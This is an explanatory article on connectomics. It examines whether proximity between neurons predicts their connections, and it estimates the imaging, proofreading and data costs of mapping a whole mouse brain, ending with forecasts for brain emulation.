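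Their replacement algorithm first removes some potential synapses at random. It then deletes every connection with too few synapses left, so that the remaining pairs of cells are joined by several. Finally, it removes whole connections at random until the density of synapses along each axon matches measurements. The connections removed in this last step represent places where the circuit could rewire itself later.

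Touches between nerve cells predict the average number of synapses per connection fairly well. A model that used touches to estimate this number for 38 types of connection, without measurements specific to each type, had a correlation of 0.87 with published values, and only three types were significantly off. The model's connection rates were less reliable. It connected about 10% of nearby pairs between one inhibitory cell type in layer 5 and pyramidal cells, while experimenters had found that 33% were connected.

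The second step would also tend to produce more redundant synapses than a plain shuffle, so the mouse result is compatible with the algorithm, at least in direction. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part I, anatomy)* lists this tendency to avoid weak connections as a cause of wiring patterns, separate from targeting by cell type and rewiring over time. Any of these three causes could have produced the 26 extra synapses.

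However, the algorithm keeps and discards connections partly at random, so it can't determine which particular neurons connect. That may be acceptable in a model of a typical rat cortex, but it would be inadequate for emulating one individual's brain. Reimann's team was not attempting emulation, so this last point is an inference from how the method works.

*Simulation-based inference for efficient identification of generative models in computational connectomics* fitted a simpler rule to connection rates measured in the whisker region of rat cortex. Under this rule, an axon and a dendrite form a synapse with a fixed probability whenever they pass through the same cube one micrometre on a side. The best-fitting probability was about 0.3, whereas a strict reading of Peters' rule would set it to 1.

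### The answer depends on the scale

The rule does better when applied to cell types. Giorgio Ascoli's team tested it in 2017 against a database of neuron types in the rodent hippocampus. It was right for 75% of pairs of types, and for more than 99% once the team excluded two well-known classes of neuron with unusual targets, according to George Mason University's *Building a neural blueprint by following the rules*. The second figure somewhat overstates the rule's accuracy, because any rule does better when its known exceptions are left out. A draft map of which types could connect is still useful, and the mouse study gives no reason to reject one.

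Separating the scales within a single piece of tissue required a much larger reconstruction. In 2019 Motta, Berning and colleagues, in *Dense connectomic reconstruction in layer 4 of the somatosensory cortex*, mapped about 500,000 cubic micrometres of mouse cortex, some 300 times the saturated volume. Peters' original idea held up reasonably well in this larger volume. For most kinds of dendrite, the amount in the tissue predicted how many synapses they received from thalamic axons, though smooth dendrites were among the exceptions. No version of the rule could explain why inhibitory axons formed so many of their synapses close to cell bodies.

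For each of 6,979 axons, Motta and colleagues then measured how much membrane of five kinds of target, such as cell bodies and smooth dendrites, lay within a given distance. Within 1 to 5 micrometres, the amount of nearby membrane explained between 16% and 90% of the variation in what excitatory axons connected to. The range is wide partly because the result changes with distance, and partly because the higher estimates correct for the noise that comes from sampling only ten or so synapses per axon. Predictions were much worse at 10 to 20 micrometres, which is about as precisely as researchers can align neurons from different animals under a light microscope. The team therefore considers it implausible to infer circuits from such alignments.

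The 90% figure is compatible with the 2015 result, because Motta's team predicted the kind of target, while the shuffle tested which individual dendrite an axon connects to. An axon surrounded by spiny dendrites will mostly connect to spiny dendrites, even if it connects preferentially to some of them.

### What shape alone can produce

Udvary, Harth and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of neuron morphology on cortical network architecture*, object to treating results like these as evidence that some special mechanism matches partners. Researchers tend to infer one when overlapping cells fail to connect, or connect several times. Udvary's team calculated what would happen without such a mechanism. They divided a model of rat cortex into small cubes and assumed that within each cube, any site on an axon was equally likely to join any suitable site on another cell.

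One example shows why closeness is a poor guide to individual connections. In a cube 50 micrometres on a side, an axon from a layer 2 neuron has ten places where it can form a synapse, and a layer 5 neuron has 114 spines. The cube contains 129,263 receiving sites in total, so the expected number of synapses between the two cells there is about 10 × 114/129,263, or 0.009. Across the model, more than 99% of overlapping pairs of branches remained unconnected because there were so many other possible partners.

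For a volume the size of Motta's, the model predicted roughly 100,000 pairs of branches with one synapse, 4,000 with two and 150 with three, in line with the real counts. Udvary and colleagues conclude that breaking Peters' rule does not prove that neurons use specific mechanisms to choose partners. *Spatial continuity of neurons explains non-random network architecture* also attributes much of the cortex's non-random wiring to the shape of its cells.

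This is a good objection to treating redundancy itself as proof of preference, but it is weaker against the shuffle, which already allows for 52 redundant synapses from geometry and chance. Udvary's model leaves out the exact paths of branches inside each cube, so it does not test whether real touches produce the other 26. The agreement with Motta's counts doesn't settle this either, because the counts were compared with the spread across 252 simulated volumes, and an excess of the size found in 2015 might not stand out. Udvary's team also acknowledge that some patterns, such as certain three-neuron loops, do not follow from shape.

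### When closeness is held constant

Testing whether anything besides closeness matters requires comparing connected neurons with unconnected ones that came just as close. MICrONS, a project that mapped part of a mouse's visual cortex after recording how its neurons responded to videos, made this comparison possible for large numbers of cells. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset.

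Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, compared each neuron's actual partners with cells whose dendrites ran near its axon without connecting. The partners responded to visual features more similar to those the neuron responded to. Responding to the same part of the visual field did not help predict fine-scale connections beyond what closeness already explained. Similarity in preferred features is therefore a plausible candidate for what the 2015 tests could not identify, although the 2025 study examined a different area of cortex. The result leaves open whether similar cells tend to connect or connected cells become similar.

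Inhibitory neurons, which the shuffle left out, vary widely. *Cell-type-specific inhibitory circuitry from a connectomic census of mouse visual cortex*, also based on MICrONS, reports that some types are highly selective and others connect broadly to whatever cells are within reach. A few had very specific targets but showed no sign of selectivity beyond growing their axons in the right place. For these cells, closeness predicts connection very well. But they might have grown more widely when the animal was young and later lost the branches that reached the wrong partners. In that case, closeness in the adult brain would be partly a result of which cells connected, and a model that used it to predict the wiring would be treating an effect as a cause.

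## What the study implies about the cost of mapping a whole brain

If closeness doesn't reveal which cells connect, anyone who wants the wiring of a particular brain has to image and trace that brain. Kasthuri and colleagues report how long tracing took and how fast the microscope ran, but they give no sums of money and don't say what mapping a whole brain would cost. Any figure for a whole brain based on their work, in years or dollars, is therefore an extrapolation.

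### Tracing and imaging rates

Colouring by hand took about 15 minutes per cubic micrometre. At that rate, the saturated volume would take one person 375 hours, or a little over nine weeks of full-time work. The 64,000 cubic micrometres that the team considered tracing would have taken 16,000 hours, or eight years for someone who works 2,000 hours a year. One press report described this as two people working for two years, which would be half as much labour.

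Imaging was far quicker. The microscope recorded a million pixels a second, but overheads roughly halved its effective speed. Each pixel covers 3 by 3 nanometres of a section 29 nanometres thick, so a block of 64,000 cubic micrometres contains about 245 billion pixels and takes nearly six days to record. The paper also gives the block's volume as 80,000 cubic micrometres, which would take about seven days.

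A mouse brain has a volume of about 450 cubic millimetres, or 450 billion cubic micrometres. Tracing it by hand at the 2015 rate would take about 112 billion hours, or 56 million working years. At an assumed wage of $25 an hour, the tracing would cost $2.8 trillion. The same microscope would need about 110,000 years to image the brain. These estimates assume the whole brain is as hard to trace as one spot in layer 5, but an error of a factor of two or three would make no practical difference.

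The imaging figure was already out of date when the paper appeared. In 2014 Lichtman's laboratory estimated that it could take 16 images a day, each covering a square millimetre at 4 nanometres per pixel. At that rate, imaging a cubic millimetre cut into 33,333 sections would take about six years, and imaging the mouse's cortex alone would take more than 600. But the laboratory had just received a microscope that scans with many beams at once, and it expected such machines to image about 1,000 sections a day, which would cut the time for a cubic millimetre to just over a month. At that rate, ten of these microscopes could image a whole mouse brain in about four years.

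No comparable machine existed for tracing. The laboratory thought that tracing very large datasets by hand would eventually take the equivalent of millions of people, so software would have to do it. Some experts doubted that software would soon trace as well as people. They compared the problem to reading cursive handwriting, which varies so much between writers that programs struggle with it. Lichtman's laboratory replied that the neurons of one species are more like the handwriting of one person, with a limited set of shapes that a program could learn. But at the 2015 estimate of 6.7 repairs per cubic micrometre, a mouse brain would still need about three trillion.

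### The bottleneck moves to proofreading

Within a decade, software was tracing volumes hundreds of thousands of times larger than the one Kasthuri's team had finished. For the MICrONS map of mouse visual cortex, Bae and colleagues cut 27,972 sections in 12 days, with people watching the machine around the clock. Five automated microscopes took about six months to image a little under one cubic millimetre and produced 2 petabytes (2,000 terabytes) of data. Software found half a billion synapses. When the paper came out in 2025, people had corrected only a subset of the neurons and were still proofreading.

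The New York Times (2025) describes MICrONS as a $100 million effort. The project also recorded the living animal's neurons and developed many of its own tools, so a second cubic millimetre should cost much less. Multiplying $100 million by 450 to cover a whole mouse brain, which gives $45 billion, is therefore a poor guide to the cost.

Wellcome, a British medical charity, produced a more careful estimate in 2023. Its report, *Scaling up connectomics*, estimates that proofreading a whole mouse brain might take about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time, and would use more time and money than any other step. Schons (2026), in *Building Brains on a Computer*, reports Wellcome's cost estimates as $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading. Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, adds $800 million for aligning and segmenting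 the images. Payne also states that proofreading accounts for more than 95% of the total, but that is true only at the very top of the range, and the share falls to about 86% at the bottom.

The imaging estimate assumes 20 electron microscopes running for five years, or 100 microscope-years. At the speed of the MICrONS machines, a mouse brain would need about 1,200 microscope-years. The plan therefore relied on microscopes about 12 times faster, a smaller speedup than the laboratory had hoped in 2014 to get from multibeam machines.

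The labour estimate is harder to reconcile with other figures. It works out at just under three hours for each of a mouse's 70 million neurons. Schons writes that proofreading one mouse neuron costs about $1,000 and can take 40 hours or more, against 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron. At that price, proofreading the whole mouse brain would cost $70 billion. Economies of scale may explain some of the gap in hours. Separating two fused cells repairs both, so in a project that corrects every neuron, part of the work on each new one would already be done. This seems unlikely to save more than nine-tenths of the labour.

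Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost per neuron fell from $16,500 for the original worm connectome to roughly $100 for recent work on larval zebrafish. At $100 each, the 70 million neurons in a mouse brain would cost $7 billion to map. Mapping them for $1 billion would require a cost of about $14 each, one-seventh of the zebrafish figure, even though mouse neurons are much bigger and more complicated.

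### What the complete fly map cost

The male fruit fly offers another check on the labour estimate. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, mapped its entire brain and nerve cord, a volume of 0.082 cubic millimetres. Seven microscopes took 13 months to collect the images. Proofreading the 166,691 neurons took about 44 person-years, or roughly half an hour per neuron.

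Scaling this up by the number of neurons gives about 18,500 person-years for a mouse brain, while scaling by volume gives about 240,000. The first figure is almost certainly too low, because a mouse neuron has far more branches to check than a fly neuron. The second is probably too high, because fly neurons are finer, so more of them have to be traced in each cubic micrometre. Wellcome's figure of 100,000 person-years falls between the two.

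The fly map is also incomplete, although it is called complete. Berg's team assigned 94% of the sending sites of synapses to a proofread neuron, but only 42% of the receiving sites. Both ends belong to proofread neurons in about 40% of the detected connections. The rest mostly end on small twigs that nobody has joined to a cell. This is good enough for many purposes, since two fly neurons often share many synapses and a sample of them reveals the connection. The test of closeness in the mouse, however, depended on tracing everything. Tracing a whole brain to that standard would cost more than tracing it to the standard of the fly map.

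### Making the errors cheaper to fix

PATHFINDER, a program that Google released in May 2025, automates part of the proofreading. It segments the images and proposes ways of joining the fragments. A neural network trained on thousands of human-verified reconstructions then scores whether each result has the shape of a real neuron. The program rejects any merger that would produce an implausible shape, a judgement that people previously had to make.

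PATHFINDER's developers tested it on the axons in a block of mouse cortex and found that it increased proofreading throughput by up to 84 times relative to earlier estimates for a whole mouse brain. Schons gives its speed as 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour, compared with four for hand colouring in 2015.

These estimates of the labour needed to map a mouse brain are converted to working years of 2,000 hours. All except Wellcome's are extrapolations.

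| Basis | Working years |
|---|---|
| Hand colouring at the 2015 rate | 56 million |
| 40 hours per neuron, from Schons | 1.4 million |
| Male fly's rate, scaled by volume | 240,000 |
| Wellcome's estimate | 100,000 |
| Male fly's rate, scaled by number of neurons | 18,500 |
| PATHFINDER's reported speed | 3,300 |

Dividing Wellcome's proofreading costs by 84 gives $83–250 million. Proofreading would then cost about as much as imaging, and alignment and segmentation would be the largest item at $800 million. This is the best case, because 84 is an upper figure and many axons in a whole brain run much further than any block of cortex researchers have imaged so far, which creates more chances for tracing errors.

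Another approach is to use a light microscope instead of an electron microscope. *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* (Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues, 2025) describes LICONN, a method that embeds tissue in a gel that swells in water and stretches the tissue to about 16 times its original width. A fairly ordinary light microscope can then distinguish details that were originally 20 nanometres apart. LICONN can also show where particular molecules are, which the 2015 images could not.

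Using a method called LICONN, Tavakoli's team imaged almost a million cubic micrometres of mouse cortex in six and a half hours, about 300 times the volume per hour that Kasthuri and colleagues imaged. The gain comes partly from coarser images, since each LICONN voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) covers about nine times as much tissue. At that rate, one microscope would still need about 350 years to image a whole mouse brain, and 70 would need about five. LICONN also expands tissue before imaging, so the brain would swell to nearly two litres.

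The images are somewhat harder to read than Kasthuri's. An expert could confidently trace 285 of 306 spine heads (93%) back to a dendrite, whereas the 2015 tracers connected all 568 of their spines. In a separate test, two people followed 37 stretches of axon totalling 880 micrometres and took one wrong turn. That is very good over short distances, but at that rate, tracing an axon several millimetres long would produce several mistakes.

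E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, wants to make such mistakes easy to catch. Its method, PRISM, makes each neuron produce a random combination of marker proteins, which fill the cell and act as a barcode. If a fibre disappears at a difficult spot, software can look for a fragment with the same barcode on the other side. E11 Bio (2025) estimates that PRISM provides more than 750 times as many distinguishable labels as earlier methods that gave each neuron a colour.

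Payne describes a pilot with 18 proteins, each present or absent, which allows 2¹⁸, or 262,144, different barcodes. With 70 million neurons in a mouse brain, hundreds would share each barcode, but software only has to distinguish neurons that are close together. Parts of at most 1,600 neurons pass through the saturated volume from 2015. If all barcodes were equally common, a given neuron in that volume would have about a 0.6% chance of sharing its barcode with another. The true rate of confusion would be higher, because real barcodes are unlikely to be so evenly distributed and some proteins will fail to show up in the thinnest fibres.

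Even with cheaper proofreading, the amount of data would be a problem. At the resolution Kasthuri and colleagues used, imaging a whole mouse brain would produce about 1.7 million terabytes at one byte per pixel. Abbott, Bock and colleagues (2020), in *The Mind of a Mouse*, expected about a million, and Wellcome's plan assumed half that. Payne writes that storing the raw images in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion, so computers would have to compress them as they arrive. Any detail lost in compression could be recovered only if the tissue survived, as it does on the Harvard group's wafers.

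### Where mouse mapping stood in 2026

The final version of the male fly's map appeared on 3 September 2026. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) calls it the largest whole-brain connectome to date, and Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes work on mice as ongoing. No mouse brain had a complete connectome then, and the MICrONS volume is about 1/500 of a mouse brain.

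Schons reports that a US National Institutes of Health programme launched in 2023 aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build what is needed for a complete map by 2033. A thirtieth is about 15 cubic millimetres, or 16 times the MICrONS volume. UKRI's *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology* also lists a project at the laboratory whose title includes the words "to the mouse and beyond".

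Not everyone thinks a whole mouse brain should come next. Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the 21 million images behind the female fly's connectome, now leads a $19 million effort to make connectome technology available to researchers who lack access to it. He prefers many smaller, comparative projects to another "Mount Everest" connectome, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). Wellcome's plan includes both, because a single reference brain would be of limited use without smaller volumes from other mice to compare it with.

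Some of the obstacles involve handling the tissue rather than software. Abbott and colleagues' list of problems to solve includes staining a whole brain evenly with osmium and slicing it without losing anything. The MICrONS team's cubic millimetre is in two parts because of trouble during sectioning and imaging. Mapping a whole brain would require keeping hundreds of times as much tissue intact.

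### Forecasts for emulation

In December 2024 Payne predicted an entire mouse connectome within five years, at a hundredth of the expected cost. E11 Bio planned to achieve this by increasing both the number of barcodes and the volume imaged about tenfold each year. Payne leads the effort, so his forecast warrants some caution. Schons, who is nearly as hopeful, sees a path to a mouse connectome in about five years for $100 million, though elsewhere in the same essay he estimates that the first one would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

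His forecasts for emulation are longer-term and much less certain. He expects an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's, within three to eight years. If that works, he suggests the first convincing mouse emulation could cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, and the first human one could cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. He adds that the costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, which could delay a human emulation until near the end of the century.

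His figure of tens of billions of dollars for a human emulation looks optimistic even by his own numbers. He estimates that the wiring diagram alone would cost about $100 billion for the first human brain at current prices for microscopes and storage, so that equipment would have to become much cheaper.

Schons also doubts that AI will shorten the schedule as much as it has in other fields. Most of the pipeline handles physical tissue, which absorbs stain and swells at a rate set by chemistry. A delay at any of dozens of steps also holds up the rest. Faster AI would help most with segmentation and proofreading, where progress has already been quickest.

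Zanichelli and colleagues give a more basic reason for doubt. They expect maps of wiring to keep growing while recordings of single neurons cover only a small part of any large brain for the foreseeable future. Researchers would have to infer the behaviour of the other neurons from their structure and molecules, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. Even if a mouse connectome is finished on Payne's schedule, it might not be enough to simulate a mouse brain.

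Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many animals or people, because no single brain will yield enough. The result would be a generic brain without any individual's memories or personality. Emulating a particular person would require all the missing data from that person's own brain, and Schons doesn't predict when that will happen.
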